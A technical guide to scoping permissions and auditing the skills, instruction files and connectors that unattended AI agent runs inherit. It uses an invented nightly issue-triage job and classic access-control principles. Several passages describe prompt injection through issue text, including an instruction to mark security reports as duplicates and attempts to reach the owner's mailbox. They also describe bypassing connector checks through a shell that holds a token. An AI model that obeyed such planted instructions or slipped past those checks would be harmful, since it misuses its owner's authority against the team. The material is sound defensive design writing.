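# Permission Scoping and Instruction Auditing for Unattended AI Agents

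## Unattended runs, skills, instructions and permissions

An AI agent is a language model together with software that acts on the model's output by reading files, running commands and calling outside services. In an interactive session, a person types a request, watches the work and answers when the software asks for approval. A schedule or an event starts an unattended run, and no one is there to watch it or answer approval requests. The owner must therefore decide beforehand what the run may do and what guidance it will work from, and can find out only later whether those decisions worked.

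Take an invented job called nightly-triage. Each night it reads the new issues (bug reports and requests) in one software repository, attaches labels to them and posts one summary to a team's chat channel. It works from two packages of written guidance, "issue-triage" and "team-digest". The job is an ordinary one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests nearly the same thing to its customers: in Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, as it stood in April 2026, a weeknight run reads the issues that people opened since the last run, labels them, assigns owners and posts a summary to Slack. (Anthropic has since renamed routines "cloud scheduled tasks".)

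### From trigger to result

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, loads the instructions, offers the model a set of tools, and carries out or refuses what the model asks for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it, as Anthropic explains in its glossary for the product (a copy that covers version 2.1.283). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which covers version 2.1.217, sets out the cycle that such a harness runs. Applied to nightly-triage, it goes like this:

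1. The schedule fires, and the harness reads the job definition, the stored description of the job's prompt, skills, tools and limits.
2. The harness assembles what the model will see: the prompt, the standing instructions, short descriptions of the available skills and a definition of each tool.
3. The model responds with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. Here its first call would probably ask for the issues opened since the previous night.
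4. The harness checks the call against the job's permissions. It either executes the call and hands back the issues, or refuses and hands back a rejection message.
5. The model reads the result and proposes the next call: a label for one issue, a label for another, eventually a post to the channel.
6. When the model produces a response with no tool call in it, the loop ends, and the harness returns the final text with the cost and an identifier for the session.

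A refusal in the fourth step does not stop the run. According to Anthropic, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Anthropic's harness marks a run as a "success" when the model finishes normally, apparently even if Claude's last message says it could not post the digest, so anyone who reads only the final status could miss the failure.

A tool is one action that the harness offers the model, such as reading a file or adding a label. A connector is a link to an outside service that supplies more tools, often through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for joining AI systems to data and services. Anthropic uses "connector" more narrowly, for an MCP server that a user has added to a claude.ai account. The wider sense suits nightly-triage better because the job needs links to the issue tracker and the chat service, wherever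 someone configured them.

Each connector uses a credential, which is a token, key or password that the outside service accepts as proof of who is calling. In the routines of April 2026, the credentials belonged to the person who created the routine. Anthropic warned that commits would carry that person's GitHub name and that Slack messages would come from their linked account. If nightly-triage works this way, a colleague who reads a strange message in the channel will see the owner's name on it. The chat service has no way to distinguish the job from its owner either, and unless someone has issued a narrower credential, the job may be able to do much of what the owner can do there.

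### Instructions and permissions

The guidance for a run comes in several forms, including skills and instruction files. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, for one kind of task. An instruction file is a standing text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness gives the model regardless of the task. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, but loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the model reads a file in that subfolder. It loads only a skill's name and description at the start, and loads the body when the model or a user invokes the skill.

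The effective instruction set, which is all the instruction text that reaches the model during a run, therefore grows as the run proceeds. Even if the owner of nightly-triage installed the "issue-triage" skill correctly, a run may never load the skill's body because the model did not match the skill's description to the task.

The issues also enter the model's context, as tool results, and a stranger may have written them. In a prompt injection, someone puts hostile instructions in such material, hoping the model will follow them. An attacker might describe a plausible crash in an issue, then instruct any automated system reading it to mark every open security report as a duplicate. Nightly-triage has to read issues to do its job, so its owner cannot prevent prompt injection by keeping untrusted text out.

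Instructions influence what the model attempts, but the harness executes only what the permissions allow. Anthropic writes that Claude will follow a written "never do this" most of the time, but that the rule can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or under prompt injection. Anything that absolutely must not happen therefore calls for a permission or a hook (a handler that the harness triggers at a fixed point, such as before each tool call). Instructions can also be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model's context and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A permission rule still applies, because the harness enforces it from outside the conversation.

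An agent may not follow a line in "issue-triage" that reads "do not close issues", but it cannot close them if the tool for closing issues is withheld and no other tool can do the same thing. A skill file in Claude Code can contain both instructions and enforced limits, because its header can register a hook. To tell which lines are enforced, a reviewer has to look at what the harness does with each one.

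Permissions limit the damage a run can do, but they do not ensure that it does the right work, so checking permissions alone is not enough. Suppose nightly-triage has exactly the access it needs but loads last year's labelling guide. Its owner authorised every call it makes and the harness refuses none of them, but the labels are still wrong.

### When nobody can answer

In an interactive session, the harness can execute a tool call, refuse it, or prompt the user for approval. When nobody is there to respond, the prompt can stall the run, the harness can refuse the call, or someone can approve the call in advance.

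Local scheduled tasks in the Claude desktop app stall at permission prompts. In its documentation for those tasks (app version 1.1.5368 or later), Anthropic tells users to find the stalled run's session and answer the prompt there. A user named jld describes the same behaviour in Google Antigravity, an agent-based coding tool. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, jld complains of waking to find that a scheduled task had been waiting for permission to use MCP tools, with no visible way to approve such tools as a group. jld also asks what he or she might be missing, so a setting may have existed, and one person's report doesn't show how common the failure is.

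Refusing a call lets the run continue. According to Anthropic, in the default mode of its developer kit, the harness passes any call the rules do not cover to an approval function written by the operator, and denies the call if there is no such function. If nightly-triage had lacked approval to post, the channel would have been empty in the morning whether the run stalled or the call was refused. But a stall on an early call holds up every later step, whereas after a refusal the job can still label its issues.

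Of these outcomes, only advance approval gets the whole job done. For the desktop app, Anthropic recommends first running the task by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. Future runs then skip most of those prompts, but some MCP tools require a person on every call and will stall every run that uses them. The cloud routines of April 2026 had no prompts, so the owner gave approval by choosing the repositories, network access and connectors. Either way, the person approves a class of actions after seeing few or no examples of it. For example, someone who clicks "always allow" on a harmless test digest also approves next month's digest, which will draw on issues that nobody has written yet.

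### Older principles of access control

Computer security dealt with programs that act on people's behalf long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control what running programs can access. Three of them apply directly to unattended runs.

**Least privilege** means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. Saltzer and Schroeder add that when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit because fewer hold it. Nightly-triage needs permission to read issues and set labels in one repository and to post in one channel, but not to push code.

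**Fail-safe defaults** means that access is denied unless it has been explicitly permitted. A list of what is permitted is now called an allowlist. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of forbidden tools. If the owner of nightly-triage forgets to allow the labelling tool, the job fails and somebody notices. If the owner instead lists forbidden tools and forgets one, the job runs as usual and the omission may go unnoticed for months. Saltzer and Schroeder call refusal safe because people detect it quickly, but that requires someone to see it. At night, the harness has to record the refusal and put it where the owner will look.

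**Complete mediation** means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, during start-up and recovery as well as in normal operation. For nightly-triage, that includes the fortieth label as well as the first, and any access by the scripts inside a skill. If a harness checks calls to the issue-tracker connector but also offers an unrestricted command line with access to the tracker's token, the agent can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, such as an "always allow" from a rehearsal in spring, because the authority behind it may have changed since.

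They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review, but the breach may turn out to be harmless.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave its name to a problem that least privilege leaves unsolved. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

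Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. Barring the compiler from writing to that directory could block legitimate output, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. In Hardy's analysis, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

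*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) later called this kind of authority **ambient authority**, defined as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the system grants or denies the request based on who is running the program.

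Nightly-triage is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it holds its owner's authority to post and label while reading text from strangers who lack that authority. If a hostile issue causes the model to post a false security notice, the job has used its legitimate access for a purpose its owner never intended. Removing unneeded permissions would not have prevented this. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security software, predicts that AI agents will multiply deputies of this kind. The comparison holds regardless of the vendor's commercial interest. If anything, the agent's case is harder, because Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a distinct input, while a model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's issue as text in one context.

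Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it would never need to look up a file by name. The nearest equivalent for nightly-triage is a posting tool that somebody has bound to the team's channel, rather than a general tool that accepts any channel name and uses the owner's full account. A hostile issue could still affect the wording of the digest, but not where it goes. Miller and colleagues write that removing ambient authority helps to make confused deputies avoidable, but does not guarantee that no deputy will ever be confused. They also write that if nobody can name a resource without holding the authority to use it, a malicious party cannot cause the common kind of confusion by naming a resource it is not supposed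 to reach.

The owner who opens the laptop in the morning therefore needs to know what the run may use, what instructions it received, and how a person can check both. What the run may use is defined by its effective permissions, the actions that remain possible once credentials, tools, rules and any sandbox (an enforced boundary around files and network) take effect. The instructions it received are its effective instruction set, including text that loaded partway through the run. A person can check both by previewing the configuration before the run and reading the run record afterwards. The run record is the stored account of what the run loaded, what it did and what the harness refused. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records could replace prevention, partly because a clever attacker can erase the traces of tampering, so the run record of nightly-triage should be stored somewhere that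 nightly-triage cannot write.

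## What a scheduled run inherits by default

The job definition for nightly-triage might contain only a schedule, a repository, a short prompt and the names of two skills. The model needs more than that to work, so the harness collects the rest from the environment where the job runs. The run therefore inherits skills, instructions, tools or credentials that its job definition doesn't list. What it inherits depends mostly on whether it runs on a laptop, where the harness draws on one person's files and logins, or in a hosted service, where it draws on a repository and an online account.

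### On the owner's machine

Suppose the owner has the computer's scheduler start Claude Code every night in a local copy of the repository. The `-p` flag makes Claude Code take a prompt, do the work, print a result and exit. As of 21 September 2026, Anthropic documents that such a run loads the same context as an interactive session, including anything configured in the working directory or in `~/.claude`, the user's folder of personal configuration. (An optional flag, bare mode, switches nearly all of this off.)

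Settings can come from five levels, which Anthropic ranked from highest to lowest in October 2026: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the user's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the user's settings for every project. When two levels set the same single value, the higher one wins, but Claude Code combines most lists. If the owner's personal file allows twelve commands and the project's file allows two others, nightly-triage can use all fourteen. The owner therefore can't narrow the job's permissions by adding a short allowlist to the project file. A deny rule does narrow them, because Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules.

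The run also gets instructions from the repository's CLAUDE.md, the owner's personal CLAUDE.md, and auto memory, which Anthropic describes as the counterpart to CLAUDE.md that Claude writes itself. If Claude helped the owner clear out stale bugs on Tuesday, Wednesday night's run could load a note about how the owner likes old issues handled. The owner's personal skills are available too. Naming "issue-triage" in the prompt loads that skill, but a personal bug-sorting skill that the owner wrote for another project remains available.

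The run also inherits components that can take actions. Plugins (installable bundles of skills, hooks and similar extensions) load, the project's hooks run, and its MCP servers connect. If the team's project file includes a server for querying a test database, nightly-triage gets a connection to that database. The run also works under the owner's account on the computer, so if the permission rules let it use a command-line program that is already signed in to a service, it can use that login.

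A scheduled run doesn't inherit the default permission mode of an interactive session. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. A `-p` run starts in Manual mode, so Claude Code denies any action that the rules don't cover. It may therefore deny a call that the classifier approved when the owner tested the job by hand.

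In an interactive session, Claude Code also asks whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it, and it asks separately about new MCP servers. Anthropic notes that `-p` disables this verification, so the run executes the project's hooks and connects its MCP servers even in a folder that nobody has trusted. For nightly-triage the added risk is modest at first, since the owner knows the repository and would have clicked "trust" anyway. But if the job fetches the latest code each night, anyone who can get a change merged can add a hook that runs on the owner's machine before the owner has seen it. The risk is greater for a job that runs in repositories its owner has never read.

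A harness can be stricter. Google's *Trusted Folders*, an undated guide to the Gemini CLI coding agent, states that in an untrusted folder the agent connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands and prompts before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance elsewhere. The drawback is that a session relying on a project's MCP server can't do its work until somebody trusts the folder.

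### In a hosted session

Claude's cloud scheduled tasks run by default on Anthropic's infrastructure, not on the owner's laptop. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as of 28 July 2026, each session starts from a fresh clone of the repository, so it gets whatever is committed there: CLAUDE.md, rules, skills, hooks and MCP server definitions. It does not get files that exist only on the owner's machine, including the personal CLAUDE.md and personal skills. Similarly, cloud sessions in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, automatically apply configuration from the repository's `.kiro/` folder but not from the user's local `~/.kiro/` folder.

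This removes much of the accidental variation between laptops. But Claude's cloud sessions also load settings and skills from outside the repository, namely the organisation's centrally managed settings and the skills the user has enabled on claude.ai.

As of 12 November 2026, Anthropic also includes every connector on the owner's account in a new scheduled task unless the owner removes it. Nightly-triage needs only the issue tracker and the chat service, but if its owner once connected a mailbox, a calendar and a document store for other purposes, the job can read and write to those too. This creates the conditions for a confused deputy, because an attacker who hides instructions in an issue can try to reach the owner's mailbox through the job.

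The safeguards between the model and that mailbox changed during 2026. In July, runs had no approval prompts, and Anthropic told users that Claude could use every tool of an included connector, including those that write. By November, new runs started in auto mode where it was available. In this mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval. A run can also stop for a person if an action matches an "ask" rule or if the classifier has blocked too many attempts, so a cloud run can stall overnight. The job is better protected than it was in July, but the classifier can misjudge a call, a risk the owner can avoid by removing the connector.

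A strict network policy doesn't block connectors. Each task inherits the network policy of its cloud environment, which by default allows access only to package registries and other common development services. But connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the mailbox connector works even if the policy doesn't list the mail service.

GitHub access is narrower than on a laptop in one respect. The July documentation describes a proxy that keeps the owner's real GitHub credential outside the virtual machine and lets GitHub API requests reach only the repositories attached to the session. The run can still push code to those repositories, which nightly-triage doesn't need to do. In July, Claude could by default push only to branches with names starting with `claude/`. In the November documentation, Claude pushes to such branches unless the prompt directs it elsewhere, and Anthropic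 refers owners who want to control the branches to GitHub's own protection rules. GitHub applies those rules to the access that the owner connected, so a job on Anthropic's infrastructure can bypass any rule that the owner can.

According to Anthropic, a session with several repositories on its infrastructure starts in the folder above the clones and ignores the permission rules and hooks committed to each one. So if the owner adds a second repository to a task to let the model look up related code, a deny rule committed to the first is no longer enforced, even though it is still in the file.

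### Products that start from less

By default, Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, does not attach scheduled jobs to a repository. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, as of 24 November 2026, such a job loads no AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or similar file. If the owner gives the job a working directory, the harness adds that directory's instruction files to the prompt. Without one, nightly-triage would have only the label conventions included in its prompt and skills.

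Tools follow a separate rule. A job gets the tools named in its own definition. If it names none, it gets the set the owner chose for scheduled jobs as a group, or the built-in defaults if the owner chose none. Nous Research at one point describes these tools less precisely as the "normal static tool list", which could suggest the tools of an ordinary chat. If Hermes cannot read the group's setting, the run fails with a recorded error instead of continuing with every tool.

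A job with no repository still runs on somebody's machine, and its terminal and file tools start in whatever directory the background service started in, which may have nothing to do with the job. Hermes never passes the usual GitHub token variables to a job's scripts, but Nous Research recommends making GitHub calls with the `gh` command-line program, which has its own stored login. A Hermes version of nightly-triage could therefore start without any guidance from the repository but with all of that login's GitHub access.

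Warp, which makes a terminal and coding agents, runs scheduled jobs on its own servers. According to Warp's *Scheduled Agents*, as of 23 November 2026, the owner supplies a prompt or a skill and may add an environment and MCP servers. Every run starts a fresh session, and no state passes between runs unless the environment keeps it. Warp describes each scheduled run as a standard cloud agent run and makes the creator responsible for the environment and integrations it can reach. A run may still receive account-wide rules or secrets when the schedule names none, but Warp does not list them. Warp advises checking which identity a run uses before relying on the schedule to write changes.

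The table compares jobs that name only a prompt, a schedule and, where the product works from one, a single repository.

| Product | Documentation | Instructions and skills | Tools and connectors | Memory of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with `-p` | Anthropic, 21 September 2026 | Project and personal instruction files and skills | Project and personal plugins, hooks and MCP servers | Loads auto memory |
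| Claude cloud scheduled tasks | Anthropic, 12 November 2026; Anthropic, 28 July 2026 | The repository's files and skills, plus skills enabled on claude.ai | Every connector on the owner's account, plus hooks and MCP servers from the repository | New session for each run, except in a project, where a run can continue a thread |
| Hermes Agent scheduled jobs | Nous Research, 24 November 2026 | No repository instruction files without a working directory | The set chosen for scheduled jobs, otherwise the built-in defaults | No earlier output unless the owner turns on continuity |
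| Warp scheduled agents | Warp, 23 November 2026 | The schedule's prompt or skill; account-wide rules not listed | MCP servers are optional additions; account-wide integrations not listed | None unless the environment keeps data |

### Why designers choose inheritance

The main attraction of inheritance is that a job that worked by hand should also work on a schedule. An owner usually develops nightly-triage in an ordinary session, correcting the labels until they look right. Some of that success may come from a line in CLAUDE.md that the owner has forgotten. If the scheduled run loads the same file, the line still applies. If it doesn't, the owner has to find out which parts of the session's setup mattered, probably from a bad digest.

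Nous Research warns that when Hermes runs as a background service, it may start without the environment of the user's terminal and then read different credential files. This can confuse the owner, because the job reports a missing credential but what seems to be the same credential works interactively. To help with this, Hermes's error message includes the path that the scheduler actually read.

Inheritance also saves work across many jobs. A team that renames a label can change one instruction file, and every job that loads the file gets the new name. Without inheritance, somebody has to edit each job, and any they miss keep using the old label. Likewise, an organisation that forbids a dangerous command in its managed settings wants the ban to apply to every run, including jobs whose owners don't know about it.

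Inheriting connectors by default also makes setup easier, which is a reasonable commercial motive. Users who have to list every connector before running their first job do more work and make more mistakes, though mistakes in an allowlist are easy to notice.

### What inheritance costs

Two people who schedule the same command in the same repository can get different results if, for example, one has a personal skill that changes how Claude sorts bugs and the other has an extra MCP server or a different memory of past work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for bare mode, which it recommends for scripts that need the same result on every machine. It says bare mode will become the default for `-p` in a future release. This is good evidence against full inheritance for scripted runs, since Anthropic also chose the current default. It doesn't settle the question for hosted tasks, where Anthropic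 still includes every connector.

Unneeded authority is the more serious problem, as with nightly-triage's mailbox access. The owner had allowed Claude to send mail some months earlier, for another purpose, and the job inherited that permission by default without anyone deciding that it should. A default that includes everything connected conflicts with least privilege because it gives the job access to whatever its owner has ever found useful, rather than only what the job requires.

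Changes made later, during interactive work, are harder to guard against because the person making them isn't thinking about the scheduled job. Suppose the owner of the laptop version is closing stale issues with Claude's help and, at a prompt to run `gh issue close`, chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves this rule in the repository's local settings and applies it to future sessions anywhere in that repository. That night, nightly-triage has permission to close issues, and the only remaining safeguard is the instruction in "issue-triage" not to.

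Similarly, a plugin that a user adds during one cloud session may well bring new skills to later scheduled tasks. Claude may suggest a plugin that suits the task at hand, and Anthropic notes that if the user selects "Add", the plugin stays on for the whole claude.ai account after the session ends. Cloud sessions load skills enabled on the account, though Anthropic does not explicitly describe what happens with scheduled tasks in this case.

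The change can also come from a colleague. If nightly-triage uses a cloud environment shared by the whole organisation, an administrator who opens the network for another project also opens it for nightly-triage from the next run. In Hermes, the list of channels for a job set to deliver its result to "all" is updated each time the job runs. If the owner later connects a personal Telegram account, the team's digest goes there as well.

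A typing mistake in a settings file can change what a run is allowed to do. An interactive session shows a dialog at the start when a file contains an error, but a `-p` run does not. According to Anthropic, it skips the broken file or value and continues with the rest, unless the error makes an organisation's managed settings unreadable. If the owner misplaces a comma while editing the project file, the run ignores every allow and deny rule in that file. It can then use a command that one of those deny rules blocked, if the owner's personal file allows it.

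These examples come from the vendors' own descriptions of how their products behave. None gives a figure for how often an inherited setting has spoiled a job, so the case against inheritance rests on the problems it could cause.

The case for inheritance is much stronger for restrictions than for grants. If nightly-triage inherits a ban it didn't need, the worst result is probably a failed step, whereas an unneeded connector could lead it to use the owner's mailbox to send a message that a stranger wrote. In interactive use, Claude Code already applies a repository's deny rules at once but holds its allow rules until the user trusts the folder. A scheduler could likewise inherit every restriction it finds, but only the connectors and permissions that the job names.

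Instructions don't fit that scheme, because a line in CLAUDE.md such as "treat crashes on old versions as low priority" neither grants nor forbids anything. It might be the team's current policy, which nightly-triage should follow, or a note to developers that would make nightly-triage rank a serious bug too low. The harness can't distinguish the two, so someone who knows the job has to decide whether the run should read the line.

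## Naming the permitted skills and instructions

Someone who knows nightly-triage can make that decision once and record it in the job definition. If the definition names every skill, instruction file, tool and connector, and the harness supplies nothing else, a reviewer can read one short file to learn what the run will get. Current products only partly support this, and some of their fields appear to set limits but don't.

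### A job definition for nightly-triage

The definition below is an illustration. No product reads this format, although most of its fields have a counterpart in some product.

```yaml
name: nightly-triage
owner: maintainer@example.com
review_by: 2027-03-01
schedule: every day at 02:00

prompt: |
  Find the open issues that have no triage label.
  Label each one by following the issue-triage skill.
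  Then write one summary by following the team-digest skill,
  save it as a draft and post it.
  Do not close, assign or edit any issue.

skills:
  load: [issue-triage, team-digest]
  also_available: []

instruction_files: [docs/triage-policy.md]

tools: [find_issues, read_issue, add_label, write_draft, post_digest]

connectors:
  issue_tracker: {repository: example/app}
  team_chat: {channel: triage-summaries}

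writable: [scratch/nightly-triage]
```

The prompt has to be complete, because nobody will be there to explain it. Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as a bad prompt for a scheduled job, and contrasts it with one that names the server, the login, the command and the expected result. The prompt for nightly-triage looks for issues that lack a label instead of selecting them by date, so a run needs no memory of earlier runs. If Tuesday's run fails, Wednesday's handles the issues it missed.

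The `skills` field has two parts, `load` and `also_available`. The harness puts the full text of everything under `load` into the context before the model starts. The owner can use `also_available` to list skills that the model may open if needed, but that list is empty here.

The instruction file is `docs/triage-policy.md`, not the repository's CLAUDE.md. The owner has reviewed CLAUDE.md and moved the lines that apply to triage into the new file. The line about crashes on old versions goes with them only if it is still the team's policy. The team should keep the triage policy only in the new file, since two copies would soon differ.

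The definition needs both tools and connectors because they limit different things. Without the repository under `issue_tracker`, the `add_label` tool could reach every repository the credential covers. The connector might also make all of its actions available, including closing issues, if the definition didn't list the permitted tools.

The run can write to one scratch folder, where it saves the summary in case the chat service is down. It can't write to the folders that hold its skills, its policy file or the job definition, because it could then change its own instructions or limits for the next night. By default, Hermes withholds the job-management tool from scheduled runs, but an owner can turn on a setting that lets them create, edit and remove jobs. Hermes also keeps its job definitions in an ordinary file on disk, so an owner who wants to protect them has to restrict file access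 as well.

The definition includes `owner` so that an alert reaches a particular person, and `review_by` so that someone rereads the definition before it is years old. The harness could run the job without either field.

### Loading, offering and restricting

A line such as `skills: [issue-triage]` could load the skill, so that the model starts with its full text. It could instead offer the skill, so that the model sees a short description and decides whether to read the rest. Or it could restrict the run to that skill. An owner who wants a restriction but gets a loading instruction will see the right skill at work and may not notice that the others are still available.

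Under Agent Skills, an open format for skill folders that Claude Code and other harnesses follow, a harness normally offers skills to the model and lets it choose which to use. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts the length of a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens (word fragments), so a harness can offer many skills without using much context in a session where the user might ask for anything. In nightly-triage, the owner already knows which skills the job needs, so letting the model choose only adds a way for the job to fail.

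As of 24 November 2026, Hermes loads a job's attached skills in order, each as if a user had typed its name in a chat, and then adds the prompt as the task. Nous Research describes the list as the skills to load, not as a limit on other skills. A separate field, `enabled_toolsets`, limits the job's tools. If the owner attaches both skills but omits that field, nightly-triage gets the right guidance along with whatever tools the defaults supply.

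Warp's `--skill` option also loads a skill, which Warp says serves as the base prompt. Warp's example adds a written prompt that ends with an instruction not to merge. Neither the skill nor that instruction removes any of the agent's tools. The option appears to accept only one skill, in which case nightly-triage would select "issue-triage" with the option and ask for "team-digest" in the prompt.

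A skill's author can put an `allowed-tools` field in the header of the skill file. Agent Skills defines it as a list of tools "that are pre-approved to run" and marks it as experimental, with support that may vary. Under that definition, `allowed-tools: Read` removes the approval step for reading and leaves the other tools as they were. This is the easiest field to misread, because its name suggests that the skill may use only the listed tools. Similarly, Anthropic describes Claude Code's `--allowedTools` flag as letting Claude use certain tools without prompting.

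In Docker Agent, by contrast, a skill running as a fork inherits its parent's tools, and `allowed-tools` can restrict which ones it inherits, according to Docker. The same line in "issue-triage" could therefore let more tools run without approval in one harness and reduce the available tools in another. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" in his blog post *19th December 2025*.

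The advance approval also comes from whoever writes the skill, who may not be the person who answers for the job. A colleague who adds a shell command to the `allowed-tools` line of "issue-triage" may think of the change as documentation. For an unattended run, a harness would do better to treat that line as a request and grant only what the job definition also permits.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has a field that does restrict skills. According to OpenClaw's *Skills config*, an agent's own `skills` list is its final set and governs which skills OpenClaw puts in prompts, offers as commands and copies into a sandbox. *Skills config* also warns that the list is not an authorization boundary. An agent with a shell on the host can still read any file that its user account can read, including the files of a skill that the owner left off the list. The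 illustrated definition avoids this by giving nightly-triage neither a shell nor a general tool for reading files.

### Absent, empty and combined lists

Even when a field clearly acts as a restriction, the owner still needs to know what happens when the list is missing, when it is empty, when it contains a wildcard or a name that matches nothing, and when another list applies to the same run.

In OpenClaw, an agent whose entry has no `skills` line inherits the shared default list, or gets every skill if there is no default list. An agent with `skills: []` gets none. *Skills config*, in the documentation packaged with version 2026.5.7, gives the same rules for the defaults. If the owner of nightly-triage decides that the job no longer needs skills because the policy file covers everything, emptying the brackets removes them all. Deleting the whole line, which looks like a tidier way to do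 the same thing, may give the job every skill.

If a list is missing, the harness should treat it as empty for an unattended run, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. People leave lines out by accident, in a hurried edit or a bad merge, and the harness can't distinguish these omissions from deliberate ones. The owner of nightly-triage is more likely to notice that both skills are missing than that the run has a few extra ones.

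A fair objection is that a new user would install some skills, schedule a job and find that the job ignores them. The program that creates the job can address this by asking the user which skills to include and writing the answer into the file. Interactive sessions can keep the permissive default, since the user is there to notice an unwanted skill.

An owner who does want to permit everything should have to write a wildcard, so that a reviewer can see it. A wildcard also covers skills that don't exist yet. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that Hermes gives each profile the bundled catalogue by default and that each update adds any newly bundled skills, so the permitted set can grow without the owner installing anything. Even a partial wildcard such as `issue-*` would admit a later skill called "issue-cleanup" that closes old reports. In Claude Code's permission rules, `Bash(git diff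 *)` covers commands that start with `git diff`, but removing the space before the asterisk makes the pattern also cover `git diff-index`, a different command.

The harness should stop the run if it can't find a listed name. If someone types "issue-traige" and the harness skips it, nightly-triage labels issues with no guidance. Claude Code similarly skips any MCP server entry in the `--mcp-config` file that fails validation, then continues the run and exits cleanly. An owner running it by hand in a terminal would see a warning. When another program captures the error output, as a scheduler may well do, the skipped entry appears only in a field of the structured output. If the entry for the chat server were malformed, nightly-triage would label issues every night but post nothing, and its exit code would still signal success.

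Lists from different levels can combine in several ways. Suppose the team permits the skills "issue-triage", "team-digest" and "release-notes", and the job names "issue-triage", "team-digest" and "stale-closer". Somebody added "stale-closer", which closes old issues, while experimenting.

| Rule for combining | Where it applies | Skills that nightly-triage would get |
|---|---|---|
| Union: everything on either list | Most lists in Claude Code's settings | issue-triage, team-digest, release-notes, stale-closer |
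| Replacement: the job's list alone | Agent skill lists in OpenClaw; a job's toolsets in Hermes | issue-triage, team-digest, stale-closer |
| Intersection: only what is on both lists | Proposed here for unattended runs | issue-triage, team-digest |

Taking the union of several lists works well for preferences, where a person wants their own additions as well as the team's. With permissions, though, a reviewer has to find every list before knowing what any job may do.

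Under intersection, a run gets only the skills that the job names and the team also permits. Neither the experimenter nor the team can add a skill to a run alone. The experimenter can't give nightly-triage the closing skill without the team's agreement, and the team can permit "release-notes" without adding it to a job that doesn't need it. The team can also ban a skill from every job by removing it from the permitted set.

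Intersection would break some existing configurations. In OpenClaw's example, the shared default is "github" and "weather", and a documentation agent has the single skill "docs-search". The intersection of those lists is empty, so the agent would have no skills. OpenClaw's default list is a starting set for agents that don't name any skills, so it makes sense for an agent's own list to replace it. Intersection instead needs a parent list that serves as a ceiling, containing everything any job in the team may use. A product with only one field for both purposes can't combine lists safely in every case.

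If the team has set no ceiling, the run should get the job's list, J, unchanged. This is consistent with the rule that absent means none, because only J grants anything. If J is absent, the run gets nothing, whatever the ceiling permits.

An organisation may require every run to read a notice about customer data, but intersection would drop that file from any job that hadn't named it. Required text should therefore have its own field, whose contents the harness adds to each run and shows to the owner. If the ceiling removes a skill that the job was supposed to load, the harness should stop and report the conflict, because a run that silently loses "issue-triage" is no better off than one with a misspelled name.

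### A filter that scheduled runs skipped

In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a defect caused by treating a missing skill list as permission to use every skill. An owner could restrict an agent to a few skills, and the agent's main session applied the restriction. But when the same agent ran a scheduled job in an isolated session, OpenClaw included every skill. Castro's *fix(cron): pass agent-level skill filter to isolated cron sessions* (2026), a code change that closed issue 10804 in the project's tracker, describes the cause and the repair.

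At the start of an isolated scheduled run, OpenClaw looks for a skill snapshot, the stored set of skills that the model will see. If the session has no snapshot, or the snapshot's version number is out of date, OpenClaw builds a new one with a function that takes an optional filter. The main session passed the agent's skill list as the filter, but the scheduled run passed no filter, so the function returned every skill and raised no error.

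The repair adds three lines. The scheduled path now imports the function that looks up an agent's list, calls it, and passes the result to the builder.

Castro added two tests with the repair. One sets up an agent restricted to two skills, starts a scheduled run and checks that the builder receives exactly those two. The other sets up an agent with no skill list and checks that the filter is still undefined, which a comment explains means that no filtering applies. According to *Commit Graph*, a mirrored copy of the project's change history, Castro committed a third test on the same day, 16 February, after feedback from an automated code reviewer. It checks that an explicit empty list reaches the builder as an empty list, so that an agent with `skills: []` gets no skills. All three tests use a stand-in for the builder, so they show that the filter arrives but not that the real builder applies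 it.

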